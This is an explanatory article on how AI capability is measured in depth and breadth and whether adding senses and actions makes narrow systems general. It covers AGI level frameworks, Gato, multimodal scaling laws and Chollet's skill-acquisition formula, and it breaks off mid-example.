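# Depth and breadth of capability in AI, and whether more senses and means of action would make narrow systems general

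## What depth, breadth, narrow and general mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how well they do a task and in how many tasks they can do, and a system can be strong in one respect without being strong in the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could not play draughts. The only thing DeepMind's AlphaFold does is predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for decades.

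A present-day chatbot has nearly the opposite profile. It can summarise a contract, write a program and translate a letter, but its abilities are uneven, which is usually called being "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as expert at many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition are among the strongest, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. The systems differ in overall level, but the order of their abilities is largely the same, which suggests that the unevenness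 is not peculiar to one company.

People's abilities are uneven too, but they can handle most of what they meet and learn the rest. A narrow system may fall short of that only because it handles too few tasks and has too few senses and ways of acting, or it may lack some other sort of ability. Part of the long dispute over this is about words, because "narrow" and "general" have each had several meanings.

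### The basic terms

Depth is how well a system performs within a task or domain, usually compared with skilled people. Deep Blue had great depth in chess. Breadth is how many tasks or domains a system can handle at a stated level of performance. A chatbot that can hold a passable conversation about law, cooking and trigonometry has breadth at that level, but it may have much less at the level of a professional in each field. A narrow system is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. A general system is competent at most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including learning new ones.

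A channel is any route by which a system takes in information or affects the world. A self-driving car's camera and the motor that turns its wheels are channels, and so is the software interface through which a chatbot searches the web. The idea is an old one in computer science. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition reprinted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025).

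Modality means the type of data that passes through a channel, such as images, sound, text or motor commands. A robot with two identical cameras has two channels and one modality. Some modalities have no human counterpart. People read text by sight or, in braille, by touch, whereas a language model receives it directly as numerical codes for pieces of words. So Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, count text as a separate form of perception. They add LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, as a sense that some machines have and people lack.

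Transfer is improvement on one task that results from training on another. If practice at Go made a program better at chess, that would be transfer. It is easy to imagine a lack of transfer between distant tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) repeats a claim from an earlier taxonomy of spatial tasks that an agent trained in surgical suturing, where distances are in centimetres, will fail at urban planning, where they are in kilometres. The paper cites no experiment on that pair, so the claim is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. The interesting cases are tasks similar enough that a person would expect skill at one to help with the other.

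### Where the words came from

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds, from "strong" AI, the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). Many writers now use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI, but Searle's distinction is about understanding and mental states, not breadth. A machine could do every job that a person does without having a mind, and one that truly understood chess but knew nothing else would be both strong and narrow.

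The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, goes back to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, recount that Legg coined the phrase again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper, for a book that Ben Goertzel later published under that title. In the book, AGI required a degree of self-understanding, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system knew nothing about when it was created. Learning was therefore part of the concept from early on, and a system that only had a very long list of built-in skills would not have qualified.

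Later definitions differ on what AGI requires. Some still require learning, as Murray Shanahan did in 2015 when he described AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already were AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliability is not enough, and that a model that can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet count as capable of those tasks. The definitions also differ on whether AGI needs physical abilities. One of five tests Gary Marcus proposed is that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, while Legg's own definition refers only to the cognitive tasks that people can typically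 do.

### The Levels of AGI grid

The 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rates AI systems on both depth and breadth. Depth, which they call performance, has six levels, from no AI to superhuman. Breadth, which they call generality, has only two categories, narrow and general. Above the "emerging" level, the paper compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

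| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human workers hired online to do a program's tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
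| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

The placements are approximate and date from September 2023, so the right-hand column is no guide to current models. AlphaFold is in the bottom row because, according to the paper, it performs its single task better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is rated only "emerging", near the top of the general column, because a general system's rating depends on the level it reaches over most tasks, not on its best results. In 2023 it was competent at short essays and simple programs, but no better than emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

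It helps to write the definition of breadth as a formula. Fix a list of tasks, choose a level of performance p, and let

B(p) = (number of tasks on which the system reaches level p) ÷ (number of tasks on the list).

As an invented example, suppose the list has 100 tasks, and a chatbot beats unskilled people on 90 of them, the median skilled adult on 30, and 99 per cent of skilled adults on 2. Its breadth is 0.9, 0.3 or 0.02, depending on the level. A Go program with one virtuoso skill has a breadth of 0.01 at all three levels. The chatbot is therefore 90 times as broad as the Go program at the lowest level but only twice as broad at the highest, where both are narrow. Calling a system "broad" is not very informative unless the level is named, and many disagreements over whether chatbots are general arise because people are using B at different values of p.

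The formula leaves out metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, which the grid includes. In the grid, a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks, or to know when to ask for help, as a precondition of generality because, they argue, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. A machine with ten thousand separate skills and no way of acquiring another would score well on B(p) but would not count as general. The ability to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality, but an AGI need not have it. The paper does allow that a body may turn out to be necessary for building the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, in which case robotics would matter for developing AGI even though the definition doesn't require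 it.

The paper offers no test of generality, because it leaves open which tasks belong on the list, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. A critic can still show that a system is not general at some level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot, but showing that it is general requires settling the list first. Later attempts to settle the list and score systems against it have made choices that others contest.

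### Generality by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a valuable starting point, but argue that two columns are too few because generality comes in degrees. They also argue that anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know how narrow or general it is. Their scale has five levels of generality above a null value, G.0, for a system that can perform no task in any domain.

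| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks with a common structure | a Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none of the systems they rate |
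| G.5 | the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | none of the systems they rate |

The objection is fair to the table in the 2023 paper but less so to its text, which defines generality as a range of tasks and therefore as a matter of degree. The finer scale sets no standard of performance, so "mastery" of Go at G.1 and "successful" work across several domains at G.3 can mean very different depths. It also defines its lowest working level by the absence of transfer, but the levels above it by coverage. Transfer and coverage may increase together, but they are different properties, and much of the disagreement is about whether one leads to the other.

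Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, deal with the same gap by adding a "broad" column to the grid between "narrow" and "general". They aim for a system that surpasses 90 per cent of human experts in at least one specialty and keeps at least an unskilled person's ability nearly everywhere else. They thought that medical versions of language models were close to this in 2024. If they are right, depth and breadth need not compete, and a designer can deepen a broad system instead of widening a narrow one such as AlphaGo.

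The ratings by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also show that a machine with few senses can be broader than one with many. A Waymo car has cameras, radar and direct control of a vehicle on a public road, and its generality is rated G.2. ChatGPT-3.5, a text-only chat program that can act only through the person reading its replies, is rated G.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a web browser and call other software, and it scores one step higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, effect on its environment and goal complexity, but its generality is also G.3. These are two scholars' judgments about four systems that differ in much besides their channels for sensing and acting.

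### Three questions that can come apart

The dispute over narrow and general systems involves at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Narrow systems may differ from general ones in degree or in kind. If they differ in degree, B(p) captures most of the difference, and the remedy is more of what already works. If they differ in kind, narrow systems lack some ability that adding more skills will not supply. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that missing abilities, such as metacognition and cognitive flexibility, explain jaggedness, but it presents this as a presumption, not a result.

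Deciding whether narrow and general systems differ in degree or in kind does not settle whether more senses and means of action would make a narrow system general. Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree could still expect little from a sense of touch, because most cognitive tasks reach people in words and pictures anyway, while someone who thinks it is one of kind could hold that only a body produces the missing kind of capability. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, two of which are perception and generating outputs. The other eight include memory, reasoning, learning and planning. A new camera or arm does not supply any of these by itself, though experience gained through it might improve them. Burnell and colleagues expect each further sense to bring some benefit, and suggest that touch, smell and temperature could help a machine that cooks or works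 in a factory, but they say it is unclear how important such senses are for intelligent behaviour.

A high benchmark score may not show that a system is general. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. Tools make scores even harder to interpret. A model that can search the internet will do well on a history quiz, but the quiz then measures its searching rather than its memory. Experiments that give a model a new channel have the same problem, because any improvement may come from the model or from its harness, the software around it that supplies inputs, memory, tools and action commands.

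Four positions recur in the debate. The first is that narrow systems lack only breadth, so a single system with enough tasks, data, and channels for sensing and acting would be general. The second is that generality is a different kind of ability, closer to learning an unfamiliar task efficiently than to having many skills. The third, which has roots in robotics, is that intelligence has to develop through sensing and acting in the world, so adding a body to a finished mind is too late. The fourth is that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence, so the only question is which tasks a given system can do.

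## The view that narrow systems lack only breadth

AlphaGo could place stones on a Go board and do nothing else. People who hold that narrow systems lack only breadth put this down to what DeepMind trained it on and what it could sense and do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The same learning method succeeds in one domain after another when only the data or the environment changes.
2. A single network can hold many of the resulting skills at once.
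3. The range and quality of those skills grow with the amount and variety of the data, the size of the network and the number of channels.
4. So a system with enough of all these would be general, and no separate ingredient is missing.

Experiments provide evidence about each of the first three claims. The conclusion follows only if the growth continues until the system can do what people can do, including tasks that nobody trained it on, so careful proponents call it a hypothesis.

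### How its holders put it

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, restated one version of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He was recalling a document he wrote a couple of years before "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, and he thinks the two make basically the same claim, that clever new methods matter little and "There are only a few things that matter." He listed seven: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as everything else grows, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Breadth appears only as a property of the data. Nothing on the list corresponds to planning or common sense, which presumably come out of the training if the inputs are large enough.

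Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, start from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. (Sutton is one of the four authors.) At each time t the agent receives an observation O_t and chooses an action

A_t = α(H_t),

where H_t is the history of its observations and actions so far and α is its way of choosing. Only the part that makes decisions counts as the agent. Its body, sensors and actuators belong to the environment, so a new camera on a robot changes O_t and leaves the nature of the problem as it was. It would be hard to find a clearer expression of the idea that channels are a matter of quantity.

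Silver and colleagues hypothesize that the abilities people associate with intelligence arise because they help an agent get reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception to tell clean plates from dirty ones, memory to know where the plates are, motor control to pick them up, and even some social skill to persuade small children to make less mess. The designer wouldn't have to specify any of these abilities. Silver and colleagues expect that pursuing reward would by itself produce AGI, because if an agent's experience is rich enough, even a single goal such as keeping its battery charged would force it to master many smaller goals.

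Amodei and Silver's group disagree about what experience is needed. Amodei counts text prediction among the objectives that scale well enough. Silver and colleagues doubt that modelling language is enough by itself, because people use language alongside other senses and to get things done, and because no body of text covers every situation that may come up. But neither Amodei nor Silver's group thinks that each ability needs its own module.

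Critics attacked the 2021 paper mostly for being too loose. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The claim does risk being trivial, since one can invent a reward for any behaviour. Silver and colleagues saw this and made a stronger claim, that the same abilities would emerge under many different simple rewards that nobody had chosen for the purpose. They have some evidence, mainly from games, but admit that those examples are "far narrower in scope than the environments faced by natural intelligence". They also offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so a kitchen robot that needed a thousand years of practice to become intelligent would satisfy the hypothesis but be useless in practice.

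In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object that a single number cannot represent everything an intelligent agent pursues, and they prefer several separate rewards. Someone who thinks narrow systems lack only breadth could accept this, because using several rewards changes the objective without adding a missing faculty.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best evidence that one method carries over across domains comes from DeepMind's game-playing programs. Between 2016 and 2019, the company removed one by one things its engineers had supplied for a particular game.

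| Program | Learned from human games | Had the rules for planning ahead | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | no | no | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it combined its neural network's suggestions with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play, and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero dropped some techniques that suit only Go, such as exploiting the board's symmetry, and DeepMind also applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

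Earlier programs looked ahead using a hand-written simulator of the game's rules, which gave the position each move would lead to. MuZero instead learned its own internal model, which predicts only what matters for choosing a move: the immediate reward, the likely outcome and the promising replies. It was still given a list of the legal moves in the actual position on the board. MuZero matched or exceeded AlphaZero's performance at the board games, and the same algorithm learned Atari games from the images on the screen.

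Silver and colleagues recount that earlier Go researchers treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as distinct abilities, each with its own technique, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero's only reward was plus one for a win or minus one for a loss, given at the end of the game. It acquired all of these abilities together, along with others that nobody had managed to formalise, such as balancing influence against territory. So in at least one case, a system gained several apparently separate abilities by practising a lot with a single objective.

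By 2019, however, DeepMind had a general method and a collection of narrow systems. It trained a new network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play shogi. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) classes both AlphaGo and AlphaZero as narrow for this reason, since a general program would learn chess and carry some of its expertise over to similar games. That seems right as a description of the programs, and it makes the argument for breadth incomplete without refuting it. Games are also unusually easy to learn from, because a computer can easily play millions of them and the score is never in doubt.

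### Gato: one network, 604 tasks

Researchers next tried using a single network for everything. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish one network design that engineers retrain for each task, as with the board games, from one network whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) stay the same across all tasks. DeepMind's Gato is the second kind. It used the same weights to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

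Gato works like a language model, which predicts the next token (usually a piece of a word) in a sequence. Reed and colleagues turned every other kind of data into tokens too.

| Data | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Text | word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number |
| Images | squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, each of which becomes a vector |
| Button presses | whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
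| Joint positions and torques (turning forces) | values squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, then sorted into 1,024 bins with the numbers 32,000 to 33,023 |

For a game or a robot, each time step consists of tokens for what the agent observes, a separator, and tokens for what it does. Gato was trained to predict the text and the actions but not the images. In use, software gives it the current observation, and it produces an action one token at a time. The software converts those tokens into a button press or a motor command, then adds the next observation to the end of the sequence. A new sensor or actuator only adds more tokens to the sequence, so Gato is a direct test of the breadth view.

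Gato was a small model even for 2022, with about 1.2 billion parameters (another word for weights), because Reed and colleagues wanted it to run fast enough to control a robot. Control tasks made up 85 per cent of its training mixture, and text and images made up the rest. The researchers scored it on a scale where 0 was random play and 100 was the performance of a specialist program on the same task. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

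That gives a breadth, B(p), of about 0.75 when p is half of expert level. As with chatbots, breadth depends heavily on p. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 50 per cent of the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks, 80 per cent on 35 and 90 per cent on 3, so its breadth there falls from 0.98 to 0.78 to 0.07. On the real robot, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a program that did only that. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or false.

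The clearest sign that breadth can reduce performance comes from Atari games. Gato reached the average human score on 23 of 51 games. Reed and colleagues then trained a network of the same size on those games alone, and it reached that score on 44. They had deliberately kept Gato small, and they conclude that a larger version might catch up. That is plausible, but the 51 games made up only 9.5 per cent of Gato's training mixture and all of the specialist's, so Gato may have lacked capacity, practice on the games, or both.

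Later systems have surpassed Gato. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controls several kinds of robot arm and takes a picture of the finished task as its instruction. Its developers adapt it to a new task with a small number of demonstrations by human operators, and it then practises alone to produce more training data. Ordinary chatbots have long been much better than Gato at captioning and conversation. How far skills carry over from one robot to another has become a research field in itself.

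### The objection that Gato only imitated

Gato learned its simulated tasks by copying demonstrations, which came from a specialist system trained on each task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues found it best to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80 per cent of the expert's score. So before Gato could acquire hundreds of control skills, people had to build systems that already had them. A sceptic can fairly say that Gato proves one network can store many skills, but that storing them was never the difficult part.

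Reed and colleagues also tested whether the stored skills help with new tasks. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with versions that had previously seen only data from the same family of tasks, only text and images, or nothing.

- When the task was to swing up a pole on a simulated cart, training on everything helped most, and training on text and images alone gave no benefit.
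- In a simulated assembly task, training on everything again helped most, but text and images alone made the model worse than no earlier training.
- In a three-dimensional world where the agent forages for apples, other tasks from the same world were enough. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
- In the Atari game of boxing, the untrained network did better than any of the others.

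This is transfer, but it is uneven and depends on how closely the new task resembles the training data. Reed and colleagues suggest that transfer to boxing failed because boxing looks so unlike the rest of the data. Gato also needed further training to learn a new task. In early trials, a demonstration in the prompt did not help significantly. They attribute this to Gato's memory of only 1,024 tokens, since a single image can use more than a hundred.

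They respond to the charge of imitation by saying that they chose it for simplicity and that nothing in the design prevents the same network from learning by trial and error. Records of online games and human driving, and eventually web video, could supply demonstrations without a specialist for every task. They write that by scaling up the same approach, "we can build a useful general-purpose agent".

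Some of their results do support them. After further training on as few as 10 episodes of stacking a set of test shapes, Gato matched the expert that had produced the demonstrations, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better, so a system trained to copy an expert can surpass it. They also asked the robot to stack a blue block on a green one, although in all its earlier robot data red went on blue. With 500 demonstrations of the new task, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on that task.

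I would not want to lean too hard on the scaling evidence, though.

Average performance rose steadily across three network sizes, but it was measured on tasks that were in the training data. Only the block-stacking experiments showed larger networks adapting to a new task from fewer examples, and that task was closely related to the old ones.

### Whether joint training helps or hurts

If a network's range depends on data, size and channels, it matters whether each new kind of data makes the network better or worse at handling the other kinds. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its size and the amount of training data.

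Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with text, code, speech, images, molecules and two kinds of paired data. For a model that trains on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, their law is

L(joint) = ½ (L_i + L_j) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L_i and L_j are the losses for each kind of data alone, N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens. C is the largest reduction in loss possible from information the two kinds share. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition for a limited network and limited training, and they shrink as N and D grow. Joint training hurts until the sum of those terms falls below C, after which it helps. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the sum equals C the competition barrier.

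The researchers fitted the law on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and calculated that, for speech and text, crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model of 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This is good evidence, because the prediction held at more than four times the size of the largest model used to fit the law. However, it covers only one pair of modalities, and because the law averages the two losses, one modality could improve while the other gets worse.

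The competition also appeared in their training runs. In one run with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on speech stayed flat for roughly 15,000 steps while the average loss over all the data kept falling. Such pauses were rarer in bigger models.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, got a less encouraging result from 268 runs with text, images and audio. Their models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters and used a "mixture of experts" design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They separate two costs of sharing. One falls on capacity. If h is a modality's share of the training tokens, it has the use of an effective

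N × exp(c(1 − h))

parameters, where the fitted c is negative for all three modalities. With a tenth of the tokens, text keeps the equivalent of 66 per cent of the network, images 47 per cent and audio only 19 per cent.

The other drawback is that modalities can make each other's training data less useful. Text and images interfere with each other. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Images harm audio even more, while audio has no reliable effect on text or images. But when Khandelwal and colleagues split the image results by task, they found that text helps a model describe images but makes it worse at generating them. Whether two modalities help each other evidently depends on the task.

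The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Khandelwal and colleagues used models well below the size at which the 2023 law predicts a gain for speech and text. Their formula also gives each modality a minimum loss that no mixture can change, so interference with negative coefficients can fade away in a huge model but can never become a gain. The C in the earlier formula allows it to become one. Neither paper shows what happens in the largest commercial models, and both measure loss, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

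Adding channels to a finished model can make it worse at what it already does. Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on 10 billion tokens of text and 20 billion each of images and audio. Its loss on text rose sharply and did not settle. They did not have this problem with 40 billion tokens of text and 5 billion each of images and audio.

The value of a new channel may also depend on what it is supposed to teach. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of four digits. The first answer was in the picture only, the second in the recording only and the third in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one digit in the picture and one in the recording, so neither source was any use alone. Ma and Narayanan held the total amount of data fixed and varied how much of it came in matched pairs.

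Unpaired pictures and recordings helped with the first three answers but never with the fourth. Even paired data didn't help with the fourth until the network had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs some 40,000 times, counting repeats. When all the pairs came early in training, the network learned the skill and then forgot it. These classifiers are far smaller than Gato or any chatbot, and the thresholds surely differ in other systems. Still, the result suggests that counting a system's channels is not enough. A robot with separate piles of camera data and touch data may learn a good deal about how things look and how they feel without learning to predict how a thing feels from how it looks.

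### Many specialists behind a dispatcher

So a network of a given size loses some depth as it gains breadth, and a larger network can recover at least part of that loss. A specialist also has the advantage that its designers can build it around one problem. Chess and protein structure prediction remain the standard examples of fields where a specialist beats a general model working alone. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second before it moves. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins, and DeepMind designed its network around the geometry of folded chains. Chatbot developers have little reason to build these methods into a chatbot that can run either program as a tool.

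Another route to breadth is to leave the specialists as they are and add a dispatcher that assigns tasks to them. The best-known version is in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded job such as translating or designing a circuit. Together they could cover the whole range of human tasks, at or above human level, without any single agent that has general intelligence and goals of its own. The collection grows because one of the services develops new ones.

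For a collection with a perfect dispatcher, B(p) counts every task that at least one member does at level p. Suppose each of ten specialists masters a different ten tasks on a list of a hundred. Each has a breadth of 0.1, and the collection has a breadth of 1, with no loss of depth. The problem Gato had with Atari does not arise, because the Atari player has its own network.

The dispatcher is the weak point, because it has to recognise what a request needs, split it up and pass the pieces on, and errors compound. If each hand-off goes right 95 per cent of the time, a job with ten hand-offs goes right about 60 per cent of the time. A dispatcher that could handle any request would need to understand a very wide range of subjects, and this role now usually goes to a chatbot, the broadest kind of system available. A chatbot that calls Stockfish is therefore an example of composition, but it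 still depends on a general model.

Routers inside a network also offer little support for a neat division of labour. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text, images and audio all passed through the same sub-networks in their models.

Drexler answers the demand for generality with a service that develops other services. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills, and a collection of services that can build a specialist for each new task would meet that requirement even if none of its members did. How far this avoids the need for a single general system depends on how the service builds specialists. If it needs many examples and a clear score, as AlphaZero did, the collection will grow only where people can provide them, and it will be slow to handle unforeseen combinations of tasks. If it can work from a few examples of an unfamiliar task, that one service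 has most of what people mean by general intelligence.

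## The view that generality is a different kind of ability

Some people think that a service able to build a specialist for any task from a few examples would be the only intelligent part of Drexler's collection, and that the specialists would just be its products. They consider a system general if it is good at acquiring new skills, and they think no list of mastered tasks, however long, amounts to that ability.

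The disagreement goes back to AI's founders. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, thought machines should do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet sides with McCarthy and turns the idea into a mathematical definition.

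Chollet first explains why people mistake skill for intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn a lot else. The same inference fails for a machine that engineers built to play chess. This is also his answer to the old complaint that critics move the goalposts by deciding, as soon as a computer wins at something, that winning didn't take intelligence. He thinks the engineers supplied the intelligence that winning took.

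### Degrees of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how far a new situation can differ from earlier ones before they fail.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | only cases that its makers have fully worked out | a noughts-and-crosses program that searches every position |
| Local, or "robustness" | new cases of a known task, after many examples | an image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
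| Broad, or "flexibility" | a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | a robot that can enter an unknown kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme, or "generality" | entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | people |

The levels don't measure how many domains a system covers. A chatbot could cover every university subject and still be at the second level if everything it handles closely resembles its training data.

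Chollet asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, because an engineer who knows what will be on a test can build in the answers, and the system will then seem to handle a task that is new to it. He thinks adding more public tasks to a benchmark only measures more skills, because developers can prepare for all of them. The breadth formula B(p) has the same limitation if the task list is public.

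In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, he placed deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, at the local level. He acknowledged that later methods might generalize better, and his definition doesn't depend on the placement. He also designed ARC, a set of puzzles to test people and machines on unfamiliar tasks.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet objects to judging systems by their scores mainly because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task. One way is to build knowledge in, as Deep Blue's engineers did. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell expected chess to involve planning and several kinds of learning, because people use these when they play. These abilities let a person learn chess, but building a machine that wins at chess does not give the machine those abilities.

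The other way is to supply more data. Chollet imagines a program with a lookup table that lists situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. But its ability to generalize depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which adding entries doesn't change.

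His real example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. A few days after OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. A professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played for the equivalent of a little over one year without a break, so OpenAI Five had about 40,000 times as much experience. This comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI Five, because the professional also brings eyesight, a grasp of objects and perhaps years of other games. Chollet's definition therefore counts what a system starts with as well as what it practises.

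### The formula for skill-acquisition efficiency

In the formal version, intelligence belongs only to an "intelligent system", which trains on a task and produces a "skill program". That program then does the task by itself, and only it has skill. For AlphaZero, the learning method would be the intelligent system and the finished chess network would be the skill program.

Sensors and actuators determine which situations the program can receive and which responses it can give. Adding more of them doesn't make the system better at turning experience into skill, so someone who accepts this definition would not expect the additions alone to make a narrow system general.

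The intelligence of a system over a chosen set of tasks, its scope, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum runs over the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill. The terms are:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value someone places on solving it. This is subjective, and for human-like intelligence it would be zero for tasks that mean nothing to people.
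- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system meets in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. A system that learns the task only half the time gets only half the credit.
- GD is generalization difficulty, or how much the task demands beyond what training and the system's initial state supply.
- P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it has before training.
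- E is its experience, the relevant and new information it receives during training.

To measure the last three, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. H(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to work from. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and R the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. M₀ is the system before training, M_t is the system at step t, and D_t is the data it receives at that step. Then

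GD = H(S | R, M₀) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S)

E = Σ_t [H(S | M_t) − H(S | M_t, D_t)] / H(S).

GD is the fraction of the solution that R and the untrained system together leave unexplained. (Chollet's prose calls it the fraction they explain, but his formula gives the unexplained fraction.) He illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Handling such surprises takes a longer program than fitting the training data, and a task without surprises has a GD of zero.

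Chollet mentions a fast learner that absorbs enough in ten steps and a slow one that needs a hundred. The invented numbers below show how the formula applies to them. Both learners start with a fifth of the solution, so P = 0.2, and the task has GD = 0.5 for each. The training consists of ten lessons, each containing 0.06 of the solution, and the teacher goes through the whole set ten times.

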